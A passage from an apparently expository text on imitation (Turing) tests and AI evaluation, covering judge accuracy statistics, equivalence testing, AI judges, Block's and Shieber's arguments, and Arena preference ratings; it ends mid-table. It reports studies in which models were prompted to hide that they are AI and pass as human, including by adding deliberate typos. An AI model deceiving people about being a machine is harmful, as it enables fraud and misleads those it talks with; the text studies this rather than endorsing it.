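A judge who picks a witness at random is right half the time against any machine, including ELIZA. The students identified the person in 49 of 60 games against ELIZA (82%), so they cannot all have been guessing.

The ELIZA games also put an upper limit on how often the students guessed. If some students guessed and the rest always recognised ELIZA, an accuracy of 82% would mean that about 37% of the verdicts were guesses, half of them correct. The true share was probably lower, because some judges thought about their choice and still picked ELIZA, such as those who found it too rude to be an AI. If 37% of the verdicts on Llama were also guesses, the students who tried were right about 57% of the time, compared with 55% overall. When bored judges guess, they move every score towards 50%, which makes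 it harder to tell a good imitator from a perfect one.

A judge who can detect ELIZA may still fail to detect a more convincing machine. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had the human witness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were right in every game with ELIZA. When the machine had the persona prompt, they were right only 59% and 58% of the time, respectively.

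GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, had the opposite pattern. It was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA but in about nine out of ten games with a language model. GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of language models, and ELIZA is not a language model. An experimenter who chose judges by their success against ELIZA would have rejected GPTZero, which the persona rarely fooled, and kept the two judges it often fooled.

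A more informative check uses a witness only slightly worse than the machine of interest. Jones and Bergen's study included one, GPT-4.5 without the persona. Against this witness, the students identified the person in 47 of 65 games (72%), so they could detect a capable language model and not just a crude program. The online workers identified the person in only 44 of 76 games (58%), a result that guessing could produce. A series of witnesses, each a little better than the last, would show roughly how small a difference the judges could detect.

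### Whether there were enough games

Llama won 45% of its games with the students (49 of 108), but another 108 games would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 36% to 55%. The students' true accuracy could therefore have been as low as 45% or as high as 64%, and a machine that judges detect 64% of the time is not a very close imitation of a person.

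Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. By the usual convention, a result is significant if its P value, the probability that guessing would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 0.05. For Llama's result in the student sample, Jones and Bergen report a P value of 0.08 and a z of −0.961, which is the win rate's distance from 50% in standard errors. The counts confirm the z, but it corresponds to a P value of about 0.17 in a test for win rates below 50%. Neither P value is significant, so Llama passes either way, but 0.08 makes the result look closer to a failure than it was.

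If a machine passes whenever judges' accuracy is not significantly above chance, it can pass more easily in a small experiment. When judges identify the machine in 8 of 10 games, the one-sided P value is 0.055, so the machine passes at the 0.05 threshold. When they identify it in 80 of 100, it clearly fails. The judges are equally accurate in both cases, and the results differ only because the first experiment had fewer games.

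Researchers can avoid this by choosing the number of games in advance. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The next table shows how many independent games give 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold and testing for differences in either direction.

| True accuracy of the judges | Games needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 47 |
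| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Detecting a difference from 50% that is half as large takes about four times as many games. An experiment with 108 games has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%.

These numbers assume that the games are independent, which is less true when the same judge plays several. Some judges are more perceptive than others, so ten games played by one judge provide less information than ten games played by ten judges. If each judge plays m games and the correlation between verdicts by the same judge is ρ, the experimenter needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many games. With eight games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of games rises from 780 to about 1,330.

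In Jones and Bergen's study, no judge met Llama with the persona more than once, so the 108 games had 108 different judges. But each participant also played the human witness four times, so the same unusually dull or charming student could have been Llama's opponent in several games. The true uncertainty may therefore be a little larger than the interval indicates.

### How to show that a score is close to 50%

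A result that is not significant shows only that the experiment failed to find a difference. To show that any difference is small, researchers use equivalence testing. They first decide how far from 50% the judges' accuracy could be without mattering, for example 10 percentage points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out accuracies below 40% and above 60%. In practice, the whole of the 90% confidence interval must lie between those limits. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each limit has its own test at the 5% level.)

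Before seeing the results, the experimenter has to set a margin for how far a score can be from 50% and still count as equivalent to chance, since almost any score would count if the margin were wide enough. The right margin depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about fraud might accept 10 points, because people who detect a machine 60% of the time have little protection against it. Claiming that a machine closely matches people requires a narrower margin.

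The table applies a 10-point margin to five results that did not differ significantly from 50%. The last result comes from the 36 games in Finnish, excluding the three in which the judge was unsure.

| Machine and judges | Judges right | 90% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with persona, students, 5 minutes | 59 of 108 (55%) | 47–62% |
| Llama with persona, online workers, 15 minutes | 67 of 151 (44%) | 38–51% |
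| Llama without persona, online workers, 5 minutes | 37 of 70 (53%) | 43–62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, online workers, 5 minutes | 44 of 76 (58%) | 48–67% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish | 17 of 33 (52%) | 38–65% |

None of the five intervals lies entirely between 40% and 60%, so none of these results shows that the judges' accuracy was within 10 points of chance. The experiments had too few games to show this reliably. If judges were right exactly half the time, an experimenter would need about 210 games for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within 10 points of 50%, and about 860 for a 5-point margin. If their true accuracy were 52%, the 5-point margin would take about 1,700 games.

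If the only concern is whether judges can detect the machine, the experimenter needs to rule out only accuracies well above 50%. By this weaker standard, Llama's result in the 15-minute games is good evidence that judges could not reliably detect it. The upper end of the interval is 51%, so their true accuracy is very unlikely to be as high as 55%. The students' result with Llama doesn't meet this standard even with a 10-point margin.

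### Whether judges missed a difference

More games give a more precise estimate of the judges' accuracy, but they cannot show what a better judge would have noticed. Zhao and colleagues designed their experiments to find this out.

The researchers used eight short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding from a psychological test called Strange Stories. People and models answered a question about what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that a judge could not identify the machine by faulty reasoning. They then paired each machine answer with a human answer about the same story.

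Each of 3,824 people judged only one pair of answers, which avoided repeated judgments by the same person. Every pair had one answer by a person and one by a model, which was GPT-4 for about half the judges and GPT-5 for the others. Some judges had to pick the answer written by a human ("the human task") and others the one written by AI ("the AI task"). GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

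Zhao and colleagues first measured encoding, the information in the text about who wrote it. They scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition, and trained a simple statistical classifier to pick the human answer in each pair from the differences in these scores. The classifier was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. Both models' answers had fewer typos than people's. GPT-4's were also longer and more repetitive, while GPT-5's had more punctuation but were not noticeably longer.

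The researchers then measured readout, the judge's use of this information. The table gives the judges' sensitivity (d′).

| Judge | Machine answers by | AI task | Human task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values are √2 times what the three-party formula would give, because Zhao and colleagues applied the two-party formula to paired answers. They correspond to accuracies of about 65% for people looking for GPT-5's answer, about 55% for people looking for the human's, and roughly 85–90% for GPT-5 in both tasks.

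In a small experiment, 55% accuracy could easily look like guessing, but the classifier's 92.5% shows that the answers differed clearly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while each person saw one pair and had no practice. But GPT-5 also had no labelled examples and did almost as well as the classifier, though it may have had an advantage in recognising its own style.

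People did clearly better when asked to find the AI answer than when asked to find the human one. This is surprising because, with only two answers to choose from, identifying one also identifies the other. People may have a more definite idea of how AI writes than of how people write. Three-party imitation tests normally ask the judge to find the human, so asking judges to find the machine instead might raise their accuracy.

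To find out why people did worse with GPT-5, Zhao and colleagues used the same 12 features to predict the judges' choices. People still took long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. They made little use of punctuation and typos, which would have helped. In the AI task, people who often used chatbots had stopped judging by length, relied on the more useful signs, and were more accurate. They had no such advantage in the human task.

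The final measure was meta-readout, how well judges' explanations match the features that predict their choices. GPT-5 usually named features it had used, but often got their direction wrong. For example, it cited detail and readability as signs of AI, but was more likely to attribute detailed, readable answers to people. Its explanations scored 0.30 in both tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. People's explanations matched their choices better, although their choices were less accurate.

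The reasons a judge gives may not match what the judge noticed. This also applies to the reasons Jones and Bergen collected from their judges, many of whom could only describe a gut feeling.

These experiments used short, fixed answers, the judges could not ask questions, and nobody told GPT-5 to write like a person. The results show that people can overlook large differences in text, but the classifier's 92.5% does not measure how distinguishable a model with a persona is when a judge can question it in conversation.

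### Seven chatbots that rarely recognised AI

In October 2026, news reports described an experiment in which seven chatbots, acting as judges, identified only three AI participants in 98 tests (Agarwal, 2026, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*). A research group at Paris Cité University published the original paper, *When machines judge humanness*, in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

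The judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2.1 and ChatGPT 4.5. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before deciding whether it was a human or an AI and giving a probability. The human participants were 20 members of the research group. The AI participants were the same seven models, run with two prompts.

In *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, Müller (2026) describes two prompts. The shorter one told the model to hide that it was an AI and to communicate as much like a human as possible. The longer one also asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers, and occasional small mistakes. The judges recognised 6.1% of the AI participants with the short prompt and none with the long one.

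Some reports give the result as three out of 238, which makes it look even worse, but the 238 tests include those with human participants, where there was no AI to find. Seven judges, seven AI participants and two prompts make 98 tests, or 49 per prompt, and three out of 49 is 6.1%.

The judges gave AI participants an average 88% probability of being human, compared with 78% for the real people. They were evidently inclined to call everyone human, and this bias alone would make them miss nearly every machine. To calculate their sensitivity (d′), we would need to know what share of the real people they called human. If it was about 97%, as it was for the machines, d′ would be zero. The average probabilities suggest that d′ was slightly below zero, since the judges rated the machines more likely than the people to be human.

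### Why the results for AI judges conflict

The two studies set very different tasks, which may explain why GPT-5 succeeded in Zhao and colleagues' experiments while the seven chatbots failed in theirs. GPT-5 had to pick which of two answers came from a machine, so it could not call both human. The chatbots judged one participant at a time.

The machines being judged also had different instructions. GPT-5 was not told to seem human, and its heavy punctuation and lack of typos revealed that it was a machine. The AI participants in the chatbot study were told to pass as human, and the longer prompt included an instruction to make typos.

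In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were right much less often when the machine had been instructed to adopt a persona. Hager and colleagues had language models judge the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of the games without a persona and 59% of those with one, and GPT-5.5 was right in 93% and 58%. The human judges who had played the original games were right in 69% and 40%.

Results also depend on how new the judge models are. The seven chatbots were models from around the first half of 2025 or earlier. On Hager and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-3.5 was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 48%. GPT-5.1 reached 68% at its best setting, GPT-5.5 76% and Claude Opus 4.6 78%. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 50%, so newer models were not always better. The strongest judges were also newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on similar text, or even on these public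 transcripts.

The chatbots' questions may have made their task harder. They asked most often about emotions (14% of questions), memories (13%) and behaviour (11%). In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least useful.

The table compares the main results. The scores for language models are for the best judge in each study, and the score for people in the second and third rows comes from the live games.

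| Study | What the judge saw | Was the machine trying to seem human? | Best language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 answers | Two short answers | No | About 85–90% right | 55–65% right |
| Hager and colleagues, no persona | Two transcripts | Yes, with brief instructions, except ELIZA | 96% right | 69% right |
| Hager and colleagues, persona | Two transcripts | Yes, with a detailed character | 59% right | 40% right |
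| *When machines judge humanness* | One live conversation | Yes | Found 3 of 98 machines in total | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | One recording of speech | Many systems had a role to play | 63% right | 73% right |

People were better than AI judges at telling human speech from machine speech. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested as judges averaged 45% accuracy. Several, including GPT-4o's audio version, called most of the conversations human, while another was just as biased towards "machine".

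AI judges also did worse than people in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which tested people and models in group chats. The AI judges were right 46.9% of the time, even though the AI participants' messages were, on average, more than three times as long as people's. The judges evidently didn't use this easily measured clue well.

The best recent models are good at comparing two pieces of ordinary machine text but much less reliable when the machine has a convincing persona, so the evidence does not support a general claim that AI can or cannot recognise AI. Nobody appears to have given the seven chatbots' conversations to a newer model. Doing so would show how much of their failure came from the judges and how much from the design.

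### Whether there was little difference to find

If every available judge fails, the machine may really be close to human. This explanation is the hardest to establish, because a better judge might still succeed.

GPTZero was that better judge for Jones and Bergen's games. Hager and colleagues had it score the messages from both witnesses in each pair and took the one with the higher "human" score as its answer. It was right in 89% of all pairs and, unlike the language models, did about equally well with and without the persona. The human and model transcripts therefore differed a great deal, with a total variation distance of roughly 0.5 or more.

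The difference involved more than which words the witnesses used. A classifier that Hager and colleagues trained on word frequencies was right only 47% of the time. DistilBERT, a small language model that also takes word order into account, reached 78% after training on labelled transcripts. GPTZero relies on how predictable the text is to a language model, which people cannot perceive directly.

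The ELIZA games show that the students who judged Llama were not all guessing, and 108 games are too few to show that their accuracy was close to 50%. GPTZero's success makes it very unlikely that Llama's messages differed little from people's. The students probably missed most of the differences.

A difference that only software can detect disproves the claim that a machine writes exactly as people do. It matters less for estimating how many people a chatbot could deceive, unless those people have the software and think to use it. GPTZero also needs enough text, and Hager and colleagues left out the shortest conversations.

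Evidence of a close match would be stronger if several good judges with different methods, including experts and classifiers trained on the machine's conversations, all scored near chance. Each judge would need enough games for an equivalence test. The conclusion would still hold only for the kinds of conversation tested.

### Why a machine can seem more human than a person

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, with a 95% interval from 67% to 78%, so neither luck nor guessing explains its score.

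Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges can compare a witness only with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave, not with humanity itself. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than many real people do, or contradict the judge's idea of an AI more clearly.

Suppose judges believe that people use slang and machines don't. But only 30% of the human witnesses use it, while a machine told to sound casual uses it in 70% of its games. If only one witness uses slang, the judge picks that witness as the human. If both or neither do, the judge guesses. The machine is the only one to use slang in 49% of games (0.7 × 0.7), and the person is the only one in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The judge guesses in the other 42% and picks the machine half the time. The machine therefore wins 49% + 21% = 70% of its games.

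If the machine used slang exactly as often as people do, judges would pick it as the human only 50% of the time. It scores higher by departing from how people actually behave to match what the judges expect.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone are not enough for a machine to win, because it has to seem more human than the person in the other window in at least half of its games. That is true if judges weigh many signs, since they will soon identify a machine that uses slang but cannot follow the conversation. But once a machine can hold an ordinary conversation, one exaggerated habit can move it from a draw to a clear win. Judges in these games cited linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason.

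Other judges make the same mistake. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human judges read transcripts of an earlier imitation test. All three judged the most successful GPT-4 witness human more often than they judged the real people human. GPT-3.5's 40% accuracy on Hager and colleagues' transcripts is also too far below chance to be luck. Models, like people, will make systematic errors if they have learned misleading cues about how people write.

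An experimenter could test this explanation by telling a random half of the judges, before the game, that modern chatbots use slang and make typos. If GPT-4.5's advantage came from judges' outdated idea of AI, it should win fewer games with this half than with the other.

Such a result would also show how quickly a score can go out of date. If every judge in the slang example learned that slang suggested a machine, the same machine would win only 30% of its games. If only half the judges learned this, the average would be exactly 50%, even though the machine still used slang more than twice as often as people.

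## Does successful imitation show capability?

Suppose a machine won exactly half of several thousand games against skilled, attentive judges. It would clearly resemble a person in conversation. Whether it could also do what people can do, such as check a proof or draft a contract, is a separate question. People who treat the imitation test as a measure of ability rely on an argument like this:

1. A judge may test any ability that shows in text.
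2. If a machine lacked an ability that people have, judges would notice.
3. Judges could not tell this machine from a person.
4. Therefore the machine has the abilities that people show in text.

According to Jones and Bergen, Turing defended his test by arguing that if we cannot tell a person from a machine, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Even when judges cannot tell them apart, the conclusion depends on what the judges ask and what they are able to notice.

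### What judges leave untested

Turing wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". A judge can set a chess problem, ask for a sonnet or start an argument about contract law, and few other tests have such a wide range.

Judges rarely test knowledge or reasoning, though they are free to. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games included a question that tested these abilities, so in the rest the machine could pass without being tested on them.

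A defender of the test can answer that no exam covers the whole syllabus either, and that the machine must be able to handle any topic because the judge's questions are unpredictable. This is a fair answer if the questions are a reasonable sample of what the test is meant to cover. In these games most of the questions were small talk, so the results mainly support a conclusion about small talk. Experimenters could get a better sample by assigning each judge a random topic.

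Jones and Bergen suggest that judges avoid logic and arithmetic because computers have become so good at them. People may now regard social intelligence as the hardest human trait to imitate. If so, the judges chose sensibly, since a sum that both witnesses can do does not help identify the human. A test can therefore be a good way to identify the human and still provide little evidence of whether the machine can reason.

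### Whether judges would notice a missing ability

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford object that the imitation game is an experiment designed to detect no difference, which psychology students learn early to avoid. When a judge finds no difference, either the machine is genuinely intelligent or the judge was "not clever enough to ask sufficiently telling questions". We would need a theory of intelligence to know which questions are telling, but Turing's game was meant to let us do without one.

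One example comes from the version of the imitation game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, and to say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this research will look for the difference, so a man who wants to win has to know it too. Researchers may later find other such differences, so nobody can say when the judge has asked enough questions.

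Including a deliberately weak witness only partly tests whether judges would notice that a model lacks an ability. When judges identify GPT-4.5 without its persona, they show that they can recognise a chatbot's manner, but not that they would notice something it cannot do. A more relevant check would test whether judges can identify a model that converses well but lacks one particular ability, such as planning a route.

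There is evidence that win rates do not follow ability. GPT-4o without a persona won about as often as ELIZA, and Zhang and colleagues found little correlation between captioning programs' success at imitation and their standard scores.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine might reply sensibly to anything a judge could type and still have no intelligence. He thought human judges could wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. His objection does not depend on either error, because the machine he imagined really can give sensible replies.

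A team of programmers writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is over.

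The machine only searches a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies came from the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant but no evidence that this person can play chess.

Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, though he did not require the system to work like a human brain. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they conversed as we do but processed information very differently.

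His example is a stronger objection to using the test to measure intelligence than to using it to measure capability. Anyone who asks the machine about chemistry gets a sensible answer, which may be all they want. It still matters for capability when we generalise from the test, because a machine with a much shorter list would seem just as capable until a judge said something that was not on it.

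### How long the list would have to be

Block knew that the list would be enormous. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this did not matter. His target was the idea that to be intelligent simply is to be able to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

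The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He asks what passing does prove, assuming the machine fits inside the universe.

His reasoning begins with a dartboard, part of which is red. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. In the same way, a judge could draw conversations at random from all possible ones. Suppose the machine can handle fewer than half of all conversations. The probability that it nevertheless gives sensible replies in more than 75% of a sample of k conversations is less than

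e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. Shieber compares the procedure to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random challenges. Adding challenges can make the chance of error as small as needed, though never zero.

The sample is therefore evidence about conversations that never took place. A machine that looks up its replies in a list needs a stored reply for each of these too, and their number grows exponentially with length. English text is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters.

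Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The number of possible texts exceeds 10²⁰⁰ at roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the number of possible 800-word texts would exceed that. Similarly, on Block's own figures, a judge who chooses from 10¹⁵ sentences at each turn has picked one of 10²¹⁰ possible sequences after typing 14 sentences.

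A list that filled the universe would also be useless in practice, because a reply stored far away could not arrive in time. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes the speed of light into account and finds that no machine replying from a stored list could pass a test longer than about 27 seconds.

The same count can be applied to Llama 3.1 405B, which consists of 405 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 2⁴³. A complete list of that size would cover only about 43 characters of conversation, or nine words, so Llama isn't looking up its replies in such a list.

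### What the size argument leaves open

Shieber says that he has only defeated Block's objection, and that some other argument might still show the test to be insufficient.

One weak point is the random choice of conversations. Shieber himself notes that a judge who keeps to topics a program handles well learns nothing about its general ability, and compares this to a rigged product demonstration. Jones and Bergen's judges were not trying to help the machine, but most kept to small talk, which covers only a small part of all possible conversations. A machine that relies on stored replies needs far less storage for common openings than for every possible conversation. Block suggested that a machine could do as well as most people with a fairly small list and some of ELIZA's tricks.

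Judges can also do better than choosing questions at random. Shieber points out that a judge who follows up on a weak answer may expose a gap much faster than his formula implies.

A program that doesn't memorise its answers may still be far from understanding them. It can compose new sentences by a method that works for familiar requests but fails on unusual ones. The size argument shows that a model must generalise beyond what it has stored, but not how far. Finding out how far a particular ability generalises requires testing it on problems unlike those in the training data.

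### What a failure shows

The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that failing the test is not good evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought the test detects only human-like intelligence.

"Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (French, 1990) describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's two philosophers cannot define flight, so they agree to say that a machine flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft and bats fail this test. The philosophers add that a machine that fails may still be able to fly.

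French's method for catching a machine was to ask what he called subcognitive questions, which bring out associations that people form without noticing. A judge might ask both witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10:

- "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal
- "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear
- purses as weapons
- dry leaves as hiding places

Before the game, the judge asks a group of people from the witnesses' culture the same rating questions that the witnesses will be asked. The witness whose ratings are closer to the group's average is probably the human. Most people would agree that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal, because it sounds like "ugly" and "blob", but few could have explained in advance how they would decide.

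Answers in an imitation test can depend on having a human body and a human childhood. French imagined a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Bicycles, crowded hallways and long trousers would mean something different to it, so careful questioning would reveal that it wasn't human, although nobody thinks that where its eyes are has anything to do with intelligence.

French also predicted that only a machine which had experienced the world as people do could pass. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate doesn't settle whether this is true, because although the model has no body, its judges had no survey answers to compare with. A better reason to doubt the prediction is that language models train on a great deal of writing about experiences such as hiding in piles of leaves or hitting muggers with handbags, and may learn many of the associations without having the experiences. In support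 of the prediction, Zhang and colleagues' automatic judges could usually tell programs' word associations from people's, though most of those programs were simpler than today's models.

French's point about failure holds either way. If his questions expose a machine, they show that its associations differ from ours, but it may still be able to reason, learn and solve problems.

### A ceiling at the human level

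A machine can also fail an imitation test by showing knowledge or speed that people lack, which is why GPT-4.5's persona came with limited knowledge and slow typing. Hayes and Ford describe a Loebner Prize winner that was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human speed. In the same contest, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-composed paragraphs.

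A judge-based imitation test cannot measure capability above the level of its human witnesses. Suppose one model does mathematics as well as a good student, another matches a professional mathematician, and a third proves theorems no person has been able to prove. If the human witnesses are students, each model has to answer like a student to pass, so the scores cannot show which model is the best mathematician. If the models instead answer as well as they can, the strongest is the easiest to identify as a machine.

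Experimenters can raise the highest level of capability the test can show by using professional mathematicians as the human witnesses, but only to the level of those mathematicians. A win rate above 50% shows that the machine fits judges' idea of a person better than the human witness does, not that it is more capable. Rahimov and colleagues go further and take a machine that beats people as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment.

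The test would miss capabilities such as those shown in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 cybersecurity results. The institute checked whether models completed each task, so it could count the tasks they solved only after using 10 million tokens or more. A witness that visibly did this much work during an imitation game would lose at once.

Hayes and Ford think the ceiling also makes imitation a bad goal for engineers. They argue that the most useful programs are often useful because they are unlike people, and that disguising the difference is "like gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". In their account, flight advanced quickly once inventors stopped copying birds and worked separately on lift, power and stability.

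Critics also object that the imitation game measures only complete success, not progress towards it. This objection is weaker now that researchers report win rates, which can show that one machine imitates people better than another. But win rates measure resemblance to people rather than capability, and a model can raise its win rate a lot by learning to leave out apostrophes.

### What researchers make of the test now

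At a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, most of the expert speakers thought the test had never meant much, according to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* The computer scientist Alan Kay blamed people's instinctive reactions, which can lead them to be moved by a puppet even when they know it is made of wood. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence".

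An imitation test can be a poor measure of intelligence and still be a good measure of something else, so calling it "meaningless" is too strong. Jones and Bergen interpret it as a test of humanlikeness. They suggest that in 1950, a lack of intelligence was probably the main thing that would have revealed a machine. Machines have since become good at many intellectual tasks, and being intelligent is no longer enough to seem human. Jones and Bergen would still count a pass as evidence about intelligence, but only together with other kinds of evidence.

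They also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other person noticing. This matters for jobs that consist partly of short conversations, and for online friendships and romances. They borrow the phrase "counterfeit people" for systems that can do this, and worry that these systems could make people value real human contact less, as counterfeit money debases a currency.

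Passing an imitation test shows that a machine can replace a person as a conversation partner, which is only part of most jobs. A chatbot that passes for a human employee can still refuse a refund that a customer is owed for a broken kettle, and the test would reveal this mistake only if it also seemed inhuman.

Rahimov and colleagues propose keeping the test but making it harder, with longer games, expert judges, and access to the internet and other AI systems for both witnesses. The witnesses might have to order something online, build a website or make a video, and the human witness might be an expert programmer. If a machine remained indistinguishable from people in many such long and varied interactions, they would consider this robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world.

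Their proposal largely answers the complaint that judges leave abilities untested, because building a website takes more than small talk. It does not remove the ceiling. It also makes the guessing less necessary, because a judge can compare the two witnesses' websites and say which is better. In the later paper *Peeking behind the screen*, French opposes harder versions altogether, arguing that even the ordinary test is too difficult and too centred on humans to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence.

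Others would stop comparing machines with people in this way. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published "The next Turing tests", by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues. They argue that a focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AI, although researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes the three standpoints that they propose instead:

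- **Diversity** asks whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.
- **Partnership** asks whether working with AI helps people think and create, or makes them dependent and less skilled.
- **Systemicity** asks whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

This approach has no ceiling at the human level because it doesn't rank systems on a single scale, but its questions are much harder to answer. To learn whether an AI tutor weakens its students' skills, researchers might have to follow the students for years, and people will disagree about what benefits society. None of the three standpoints directly measures whether a machine can pass as a person, so the imitation test is still useful to anyone worried about fraud.

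### What a pass does support

Jones and Bergen's results show that GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama, with a detailed prompt, can impersonate a human throughout a short typed conversation with someone trying to expose them. This takes abilities that ELIZA almost entirely lacks: understanding informal English, remembering what it has said about itself, and staying in character when the judge asks whether it is human.

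The results do not support claims about much longer deceptions. A romance fraud can last for months, and the victim may ask for a video call or a meeting. Jones and Bergen suggest that games lasting an hour or several hours would better show how well models could manipulate people over long periods. The games are also a poor test of the models' own knowledge of recent events, because the prompt supplied that information.

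For other abilities, the transcript is often better evidence than the judge's verdict. A real machine that gave the answer about scansion from Turing's specimen dialogue, without having seen the question before, would show some grasp of metre, even if the judge then identified it as a machine.

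## Preference votes between models

Far more people have judged language models by preference vote than by imitation test. In a preference vote, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The best-known ranking built on such votes is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It ranks models against each other, and humans take part only as voters.

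### How votes become ratings

An Arena user types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it before seeing the names. Anyone can vote, as often as they like.

A model's share of wins would be an unfair score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, expressed as a positive number. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

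P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arena reports them on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If A's rating is d points above B's, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model rated 100 points higher should win about 64 of every 100 votes that are not ties, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64.

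The formula also gives predictions for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if one number can describe how good a model is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case where it cannot, in which one model beats another 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on a second kind. Their ratings then depend on how many requests of each kind users send.

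### The ranking in November 2026

On 11 April 2026, Arena's text ranking had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026), a guide on a marketing website. Botnation's *Chatbot Arena (LMArena)* (2026), a similar guide, reports more than 7 million votes and over 360 models.

The table shows part of the text ranking for 16–22 November, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each model's gap to the leader.

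| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Expected win rate of the leader against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
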